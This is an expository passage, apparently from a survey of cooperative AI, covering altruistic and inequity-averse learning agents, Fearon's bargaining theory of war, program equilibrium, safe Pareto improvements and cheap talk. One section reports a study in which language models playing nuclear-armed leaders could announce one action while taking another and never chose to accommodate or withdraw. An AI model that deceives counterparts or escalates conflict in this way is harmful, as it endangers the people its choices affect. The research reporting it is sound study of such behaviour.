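Altruistic players can get stuck on long routes, although a phone call would solve the problem and they would have stayed on the short routes if they had started there. The theoretical results also concern the worst equilibrium in which altruists might get stuck. They usually measure it by the price of anarchy, which is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives the tight bound that Caragiannis and colleagues derived for delays that grow linearly with traffic. If all players have the same level of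 altruism λ, the bound is (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), which rises from 2.5 when players are selfish (λ = 0) to 3 when they are fully altruistic (λ = 1). This formula does not describe a typical network, and altruism does not worsen the bound in every kind of game. When each player chooses a single resource from the same list, a bound that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues derived in *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players* (2011) falls as altruism rises.

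Roads are more likely to carry a mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considered benevolent self-driving cars among selfish commuters, with so many cars that each has a negligible effect on congestion. On the class of networks in the study, the worst-case harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and it disappears as their share approaches 0% or 100%. For any share in between, this harm can exceed the harm from purely selfish traffic, measured against the best possible routing. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later looked for conditions under which adding altruists is guaranteed to reduce congestion.

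### Building concern into reinforcement learners

A designer can make a reinforcement learner care about others by adding a term to its reward. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used a weighted average of the agent's own reward and its partner's. They called an agent prosocial if it weighted the two equally, which corresponds to a λ of 1.

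"Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones" proves that in two-player stag hunts, raising either player's concern for the other enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt stag. In the paper's simulations, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Even a selfish principal therefore has a reason to use a prosocial agent, because once that agent has learned to hunt stag, a selfish partner can learn to join it, and both earn more.

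The benefit was less reliable in groups of five. When four agents each interacted only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of cooperating. When all five interacted with each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which the lowest effort by any player determines what all of them receive. Even groups made up entirely of prosocial agents coordinated poorly. If four players make an effort of 2, a fifth who makes an effort of 3 lowers its own payoff and helps nobody, so even a prosocial player has no reason to raise its effort first.

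Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave their agents a dislike of inequality instead. They took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For player *i* in a group of *N*, with payoffs *r*, the utility is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (α/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − (β/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players *j*. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far the player is behind each player who has more, averages this over the group and multiplies it by α. Hughes and colleagues compare this penalty to envy. The third does the same for players who have less, with weight β, and they compare it to guilt.

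The formula affects the example dilemma differently from plain concern, as Row's utilities show.

| Outcome | Row's payoff | Utility with concern λ | Utility with inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 + 2λ | 2 |
| Only Column cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3β |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 3λ | −3α |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 |

An inequity-averse Row prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is above 1/3, but it always prefers to defect against a defector. If both players are like this, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other will. Envy raises the confidence required. With a β of 1/2 and no envy (α = 0), Row cooperates if it thinks the chance that Column will cooperate is above 2/3. With the same β and an α of 1, that chance must be above 8/9.

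Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in two video games with five agents each. In Cleanup, agents collect apples from a field for a reward of 1 each. Waste builds up in the water supply and stops the apples growing unless an agent leaves the field to clean it, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never if a patch is stripped bare. In both games, an agent can lower its own reward by 1 to lower another's by 50. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less and less.

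Selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two members of an all-guilty group regularly cleaned and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help there, since agents do not learn to clean by being fined. In Harvest, guilt had a small effect and envy had a large one, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined those who took too much, and they learned to take less. But the group lost a lot to fines, so its members benefited less than they would have from the apples alone.

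The damage from overharvesting appears long after the act, which makes it hard for a learner to connect the two. The added guilt and envy terms also helped because they gave immediate signals. When the researchers delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared.

Guilt-prone agents could still be exploited while they learned, and in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, cooperation lasted only when nearly every agent in a group was guilt-prone.

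### Fairness and hidden rewards

Later work has paid more attention to who benefits from cooperation. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents in a version of Cleanup where two always started near the waste and two near the apples. When all four learned from the group's average reward, and so had the same benevolent objective, the total reward was high, but one agent mostly cleaned while another took most of the apples. The Gini coefficient was 0.558, on a scale where 0 means everyone gets the same and values approach 1 when one agent gets everything.

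Their own method calculates two adjustments to each agent's behaviour, one to raise its own reward and one to raise the group's. If the two conflict, the agent uses the adjustment for whichever objective is doing worse, after removing the part that would harm the other objective. This lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.223 with a similar total. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in this version of the game. The results are averages over only four training runs.

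All these methods let the agents see one another's rewards, which competing companies would have little reason to disclose. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose removed this information. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. It then applied the same predictor to what the others saw and did, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The researchers chose the settings on one set of training runs and tested them on eight new ones. For Clean Up with five agents, the average rewards per episode were as follows.

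| Agents | Whole group | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, others' rewards visible | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, others' rewards inferred | 1,512 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse, others' rewards visible | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, others' rewards inferred, with forecast | 1,353 | 252 |

Hiding the rewards made almost no difference to benevolent agents. They produced the most, but the poorest agent earned nothing because it spent its time cleaning. The inequity-averse agents in the last row shared both the work and the apples almost equally.

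The agents in the last row probably did better than those in the row above because only they forecast what each agent was about to earn, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are better off not knowing one another's rewards. When the agents inferred each other's rewards, adding the forecast roughly doubled the group's reward. Without a forecast, a cleaner looks much poorer than an agent in the apple field based on their running totals, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat as well. Agents with a strong sense of guilt may then stop eating altogether. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had already used expected future rewards in this way, though their agents could see one another's rewards.

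The forecast did not help when each agent saw only its immediate surroundings. Inequity-averse agents then reacted to reward gaps that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed. In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw everyone's rewards averaged −1,935 because they fined each other so heavily, while selfish agents averaged 211. The uncertainty around the −1,935 average is more than twice its size, so a few very bad runs may explain it.

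Inferring rewards was also easier than it would be in practice. Every agent received the others' observations and actions during training, and in the main experiments they all valued the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, the agents still cooperated, but no group took the difference into account when dividing the apples.

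### Concern that depends on the other agent

In both recent studies, all the agents learned in the same way, so the results do not show what would happen if a selfish agent joined the group. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and for such cases they recommended strategies that cooperate conditionally.

An agent's concern for others can depend on whether they cooperate. Suppose Row's concern, λ, is positive towards a player who cooperates and 0 towards one who defects. If Row knows that Column is selfish, Row defects and gets 1 instead of 0. If Column is the same kind of agent as Row and both know it, they can cooperate and get 2 each. A principal loses nothing by choosing such an agent, provided that the agent can tell what kind of player it is facing.

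When Row cannot tell whether Column will cooperate, it has to estimate the chance *p* that Column will. Cooperating is worth *p*(2 + 2λ) to Row and defecting is worth 1 + 2*p*, so Row cooperates if *p* is above 1/(2λ). If λ is 1, *p* must be above one half. A λ of 1/2 was enough for cooperation when concern was unconditional, but here it leaves Row indifferent even if Column is certain to cooperate. Two agents that would cooperate if they were sure of each other may therefore both defect, and a selfish agent has a reason to pass itself off as a caring one.

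Conditional concern also restores the threat to leave, which the benevolent partner lacked in the joint venture. Suppose Row would stop caring about Column, and leave, as soon as Column broke the agreement. If Column knows this, it keeps the agreement and both get 2. If Column wrongly believes that Row will forgive it, Column breaks the agreement, Row leaves, and each gets 1.

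## Why do agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Both sides lose something by fighting, even the winner. Companies that go to court pay their lawyers, and states that go to war lose lives and money. If both sides can roughly predict how a fight would end, they could agree on a similar result beforehand and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from doing this. He argued that showing that war can look attractive does not answer the question.

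In his example, two states divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning works for a prize of 1 that A would win in a fight with probability *p*. If fighting does *c*ᴀ of damage to A and *c*ʙ to B, the fight is worth *p* − *c*ᴀ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ to B. Both sides prefer a deal if A's share lies between *p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ. This interval, called the bargaining range, is as wide as the total damage (unless it is cut off at 0 or 1), so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. A change in A's strength, *p*, moves the range up or down but does not close it.

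Fearon shows that both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, assuming that there is one true probability *p* that a given side wins, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. He offers three explanations for why rational parties might still fight: they may have private information and a reason to misstate it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be indivisible.

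### A demand worth the risk

Fearon points out that economists had already used similar reasoning to explain why people go to court. Suppose companies A and B dispute a patent worth 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and each has an AI agent handling the case. A would win in court with probability 0.6 and pay 0.1 in costs, so a trial is worth 0.5 to A. B's costs are 0.05 if it has its own lawyers and 0.35 if it has to hire them, so a trial is worth 0.35 to a low-cost B and 0.05 to a high-cost B. Only B knows its costs. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or goes to court.

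| A's demand | If B has low costs | If B has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 |
| 0.95 | B goes to court, A gets 0.5 on average | B accepts, A gets 0.95 |

A would not demand an amount between 0.65 and 0.95, because a low-cost B would still go to court and A would get less from a high-cost B than by demanding 0.95. Let *q* be the chance that B has high costs. Demanding 0.95 gives A an expected payoff of 0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.45*q*, which is more than 0.65 when *q* is above 1/3. If *q* is 1/2, A expects 0.725 from this demand, and half of such disputes end in court. Each trial wastes 0.15, although both A and the low-cost B would have preferred any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.65.

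A's agent has made no mistake here. Its principal would approve of the gamble in advance, so the trial is not an unendorsed conflict. If A's agent also gave weight λ to B's payoff, it would make the safe demand whenever λ is at least 1.5 − 0.5/*q*, which is 1/2 when *q* is 1/2. A fully benevolent agent would always make the safe demand, which lowers its principal's average payoff by 0.075 when *q* is 1/2.

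A could ask B what its costs are, but a high-cost B would also claim to have its own lawyers, because the claim would save it 0.30 if A believed it. Fearon proves for a similar model that costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing because a bluffer might be unwilling to send it. It can also make war more likely, since the actions that best show a willingness to fight are often hard to reverse.

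The parties may also disagree about who would win. If both states in the $100 example were sure of victory, each would insist on at least $80. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, either one side knows something the other doesn't or someone is reasoning badly. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

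Fearon suspected that bad reasoning may cause more of these disagreements than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of a particular war to a coin landing heads. The patent dispute is similarly unpredictable. A makes the same demand of every B, and whether a trial follows depends on which kind of B it happens to meet. The theory can therefore predict how often such disputes will end in court, but not which ones.

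### Promises that do not bind

Two parties may know everything about each other and still fight. Suppose A and B have a prize of 1 to divide this year and another next year, and the winner of a fight this year takes both. A would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year. A fight costs B 0.1. If B waits, A can demand all of next year's prize, because B would expect to gain nothing from a fight then. So B gets at most 1 by waiting, even if A gives up all of this year's prize. B expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now.

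A and B would both rather agree that B gets 0.7 each year than fight. Over two years, B would get 1.4, and A would get 0.6 and avoid the losses from fighting. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to let B have 0.7 in the second year. B attacks because it expects poor terms if it keeps the peace, even if it is sure that A would never attack. AI agents could be in this position if one of them was due for a large upgrade and nothing could hold it to its earlier promises.

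German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. Fearon thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war but doubts it was enough to cause one. He gives a related explanation for why Finland refused in 1939 to hand over a few small islands to the Soviet Union. The Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the islands would have helped him press for more.

A first-strike advantage can also make a deal unenforceable. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did, with fighting costs of 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6, and B only if it gets at least 0.45, but these shares add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole. Some deals are still better for both than a fight, but under each one, at least one side would gain by attacking first. In general, this happens when the first-strike advantage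 (here 0.2) is larger than the total cost of fighting (here 0.15). Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Fearon (1995) doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. Only one prince can take a throne, but most disputes involve several issues, and one party can usually pay the other. The parties can also draw lots. Mafia families have avoided wars by allocating construction contracts this way. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two princes may both prefer drawing lots for the throne to fighting over it, but neither can commit to accepting a loss, so the loser may still go to war.

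### When ideas of fairness do not add up

Agents may also reject a deal because they think it is unfair. Suppose two delivery companies could save $100 a day by sharing a van. Company A has 70% of the parcels, and its agent asks for $70 because it thinks the saving should be split in proportion to parcels. Company B's agent thinks the saving should be split equally, so it asks for $50. The demands add up to $120, so if neither agent accepts less, there is no deal and the companies save nothing.

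Neither agent favours its own side. If they changed places, the first would ask for $30 and the second for $50, leaving $20 unclaimed. Agents that cared only about money would accept any positive sum rather than nothing, but these agents' commitment to fairness prevents the deal.

Agents can fight because they disagree about the principle for choosing among deals that would benefit everyone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They use a game in which two players want to go to a concert together, either Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S).

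| | Column chooses B | Column chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants the largest total payoff chooses Bach, which gives 5 instead of 4, while one who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible chooses Stravinsky, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. A third principle, due to the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It favours tossing a coin that both players can see, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three principles are impartial, but if Row follows one of the first two and Column follows the other, both get 0.

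Stastny and colleagues trained reinforcement learners separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built their agents without consulting each other. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins could be collected only together, and collecting these produced the largest total but benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could also collect other coins alone. Some agents had learned to maximise the total and others to avoid inequality as well, and both kinds punished partners that seemed to stop cooperating. Each pairing's score ran from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best result by either standard.

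Pairs in which both agents maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and pairs in which both were inequality-averse scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with one seating and 0.92 with the other. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes mistook a partner's different principle for defection and punished it, which probably explains why the seating mattered. An inequality-averse agent in the seat with lower payoffs takes extra coins for itself, and a partner that considers only the total treats this as defection, whereas there is little to punish when the seats are swapped.

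More flexible agents did better. If the partner was following another acceptable principle, they reconsidered their own instead of punishing. Replacing one member of the pair that had scored 0.12 with a flexible agent raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member was replaced. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's principle. In the concert game, a flexible Row facing a Column that will only choose Stravinsky gets 2 rather than 4. Principals therefore have a reason to send stubborn agents if they expect the other side to send flexible ones.

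The agents in these experiments knew each other's rewards, so private information about payoffs does not explain the low scores. The researchers also supplied the list of acceptable principles, which real developers would have to agree on or guess.

### Proof instead of claims

If B could prove its costs in the patent dispute, A would no longer have to gamble. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) cites a classic result, found by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, that the informed party reveals all its information if the evidence is verifiable and everyone knows what that party wants. Those with the most favourable evidence show it. Others then look worse if they stay silent, so those with the next best evidence show theirs, and so on. In the dispute, a low-cost B proves its costs, A concludes that a silent B must have high costs, and nobody goes to court.

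A low-cost B has little reason to take part, though. If it proves its costs, A demands 0.65 and B is left with 0.35, the same as a trial would have been worth to it. A could promise to demand only 0.60 from a B that proves its costs. Both would do better than at trial, but once A has seen the proof, it gains by demanding 0.65 instead, so the information problem becomes a commitment problem.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that agents commit to reveal information only if the other agent meets certain conditions. For example, B's program might show the books only to a program that is bound to demand no more than 0.60. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such commitments allow efficient outcomes without a mediator, and show how to build them into programs that can inspect one another.

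A high-cost B can lose when low-cost companies are able to prove their costs. Without proof, when *q* is below 1/3, A makes the safe demand to everyone, and a high-cost B gets 0.35. If low-cost companies can prove their costs, and A gives them even slightly better terms for doing so, a high-cost B gets only 0.05. Staying silent doesn't protect it, because A can infer from its silence that its costs are high. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies informed parties who don't want the other side to learn everything about them, because it would then take the whole surplus. It finds that they can end up worse off than if they could not disclose any evidence.

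Verified disclosure also depends on the evidence not harming the side that reveals it. Japan could not have proved its strength in 1904 without weakening itself. A company that showed a rival its agent's instructions might reveal its bargaining limits in every other negotiation.

### Programs that read each other

According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that to make a threat, a bargainer must commit to a conditional choice, and Nigel Howard applied conditional commitments to the prisoner's dilemma in 1971. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. An equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium.

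In the example dilemma, a principal could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, the copies cooperate and each principal earns 2. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects and the principal who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This works even though both principals are still selfish and no outsider enforces the deal.

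Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because one extra space in the code leads to mutual defection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes later programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. This seems circular, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two such programs will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The programs can prove this from their code. Löb's theorem states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if their code differs. Against a program that always defects, they find no proof and defect. Critch extended the idea in 2016 to programs with limited computing resources.

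All of this requires each side to see the other's code, be sure that this code will run, and be able to reason about it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that separately built commitments may not be compatible. Such transparency is harder to achieve with language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

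In the example dilemma, an agent gains nothing by hiding its program, because the conditional programs defect against anything they can't check. In other games, secrecy can protect an agent, because a rival that can confirm the agent gives in to threats has a reason to threaten it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites a 2023 result that agents able to simulate each other can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

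Readable programs do not settle which deal to make, either. Row could submit a program that defects 40% of the time if Column's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If Column goes along, Row averages 2.4 and Column 1.2, which is still more than the 1 Column gets from mutual defection. But if Column submits the mirror image, neither program meets the other's condition, so both defect and each player gets 1. Each principal would like to commit first, so that the other has to adapt.

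*Boomerang*, a proposal for reducing such commitment races, adds a mandatory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice conditional on what the others choose. This could let two parties who had made incompatible demands avoid conflict, provided both had accepted the delay. But a party that can still bind itself outside the protocol may do better by not joining.

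### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who instruct representatives to play a game for them. The principals trust their representatives but do not need to assign probabilities to how they will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how the representatives would have played the original game.

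*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains the idea with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The middle column below shows the payoffs in the paper's version.

| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Row dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
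| Only Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects a payoff of 5 and rejects the coin toss. An ordinary deal fails because the parties disagree about what would happen without it.

In this version, Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose to, since swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is larger than in any other outcome, and the drivers can use it if they can sign a binding agreement. Under the agreement, each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip, and the two slips determine what they actually do. If only Row's slip says "dare", for example, Column concedes and Row pays it 3, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 3. If both slips say "dare", a lottery makes them crash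 with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same temptations and risks as before. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares with probability 1/6 in either game. If they play both games the same way, neither driver can lose by switching to the token game, and they do not have to agree on who would have backed down in the original.

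Making the crash less harmful would not be enough. If each driver lost 2 instead of 9 when both dared, and nothing else changed, each would dare with probability 2/5 in the random equilibrium. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3% to 16%, and each driver's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

The method requires less transparency than program equilibrium, since the drivers can keep their plans secret and only have to be bound by the result of the slips. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) works with commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. The stronger assumption is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. A language model that reacts to the wording of a game, or to the size of the numbers, might play two such games differently.

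In some games, no payment between the players can produce a safe improvement. This is the case if Column cannot concede, because every outcome except the crash then has a total payoff of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a claim that pays 24 if both slips read "dare". The drivers then swerve in reality but pay the outsider, so they are as badly off as if they had crashed, apart from the price they received for the claim. If the outsider expects each slip to read "dare" with probability 1/6, the claim is worth up to 2/3.

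Several versions of the method were tested on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Because the payoffs were random, the results do not show how often real disputes would allow an improvement.

If the assumptions hold, no player does worse by accepting a safe improvement than by playing the original game. A player may still refuse one improvement, hoping for another that suits it better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make choosing among improvements harder, because payments let the players divide the gains in more ways. In one of their examples, only one player gains, so the other has no reason to agree.

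DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) apply the idea to readable programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful, they switch to one that is better for both. Two programs that had each insisted on 2.4 in the example dilemma could then cooperate instead of defecting. For any given pair of programs this can only help, but principals who expect wasteful results to be replaced may submit more demanding programs.

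### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, who could announce one action and then take another. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

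On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the accident. That model could tell its opponent it was an accident, but a deliberate attacker could have said the same.

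No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. These results suggest that credible threats can't be relied on to produce a settlement, although a model that finds a threat credible may still lack information about what its opponent would accept.

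The results fit Fearon's account but do not test it, because Payne did not compare these games with others in which the models could verify information or sign binding treaties. The failure to settle may have come from private information, from the inability to make binding commitments or from the models' tendencies. The scenarios also encouraged toughness, since in some of them a leader that backed down could lose its allies, and every game ended with a winner.

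Deadlines strongly affected which model won. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Each figure comes from only four to eight games, so they are weak evidence about either model's character. They do suggest that a model's restraint in an open-ended crisis does not reliably predict how it will act when time is running out.

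## Does letting agents talk to each other prevent conflict?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and it binds nobody. Cheap talk is usually enough for agents with the same goal to coordinate. For example, two benevolent assistants might each leave the last restaurant table in town for the other, so that neither books it. One can prevent this by writing "I'll book it", and the other can believe the message because the sender has no reason to lie. When the agents' interests conflict, the receiver has to consider what the sender would gain by lying.

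### Promises about what an agent will do

In a single round of the example dilemma, two selfish players who promise to cooperate will still both defect and get 1 each, because each does better by defecting whether or not it believes the other's promise.

A promise can lead both hunters to cooperate in Skyrms's stag hunt, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does and a shared stag is worth 4 to each. If Column promises to hunt stag and Row believes it, Row hunts stag too, and Column then gets 4 by keeping its promise and 3 by breaking it. Column also gains nothing from a false promise, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever Row hunts.

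That changes if the hunters compete for hares. In the version below, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts the stag, but only 2 if both hunt hare.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Column wants Row to hunt stag whatever Column itself intends to do. If Row hunts stag instead of hare, Column gets 4 instead of 0 when it hunts stag, and 3 instead of 2 when it hunts hare. Column would promise to hunt stag in both cases, so Row learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

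According to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, the economists Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would help anyway. This is plausible if Column speaks before deciding how to play. If Column then expects Row to believe its promise, it can expect 4 from keeping the promise and 3 from breaking it. Experiments with people in simple two-player coordination games provide some evidence that talking helps. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) reports that players settled on the worse equilibrium when they could not communicate, and that communication moved them towards the better one.

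### Messages about what an agent knows

Agents also send messages about facts that only the sender knows. In the patent dispute, company B wanted its rival to think B's legal costs were low, whatever they really were, so the rival could learn nothing from B's claims about them. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed situations in which the sender's and receiver's interests differ less sharply.

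*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) describes a standard game in which a sender sees a number θ between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², which is highest when *a* equals θ. The sender's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², which is highest when *a* equals θ + *b*, where *b* is called the bias.

For example, suppose a roofer's agent knows how much a repair will cost, and every amount from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely. A homeowner's agent decides how much to pay. It wants to pay exactly the cost, but the roofer wants $100 more. The roofer's agent can't credibly report the exact cost, because if the homeowner's agent believed its reports, the roofer's agent would add $100 to each one.

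The roofer's agent can still credibly report whether the job is small or large. Suppose a small job is one that costs less than $300. The homeowner's agent then pays $150 if told the job is small and $650 if told it is large, which are the average costs of small and large jobs. If the job costs exactly $300, the roofer would like $400, which is equally far from both payments. The roofer prefers $150 for any cheaper job and $650 for any more expensive one, so its agent has no reason to lie.

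With two categories, the dividing line is $500 minus twice the extra amount the roofer wants. If the roofer wants only $50 extra, the agents can use up to three categories, so the messages carry more information. If it wants $250 extra or more, the dividing line falls to zero and the messages carry no information, which economists call babbling.

Reinforcement learners can discover such languages on their own. Condorelli and Furlan had two independent learners play a version with six possible values of θ, 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. The learners nearly always ended up at or close to an equilibrium, and their messages carried less information as the bias grew. Babbling was the only equilibrium when the bias was above 0.3.

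In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a learning sender with a receiver that always knew the sender's current habits and responded as well as possible. When their interests differed, the sender never settled on a fixed language. It kept exaggerating, and the receiver kept adjusting. Yet in simulations, both did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. Different interests may therefore harm communication less than equilibrium theory suggests, at least if the receiver can keep up with every change.

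### Learners that had to invent a language

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of reinforcement learners to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other agent. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

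The agents had up to two ways to communicate. The first showed each agent the other's proposals, and the second carried strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When proposals were hidden, an agent had to decide whether to accept a division it couldn't see. Some agents were selfish, and others were prosocial, meaning their reward was the sum of both payoffs. The table shows the agents' average joint reward as a fraction of the largest possible.

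| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents did not benefit from the symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent took all the items, though which one varied at random. When they could see proposals, even without symbols, they compromised, and each got more than half of what it would have got by taking everything. Prosocial agents, which had no reason to mislead each other, used the symbols to reach almost the best possible division.

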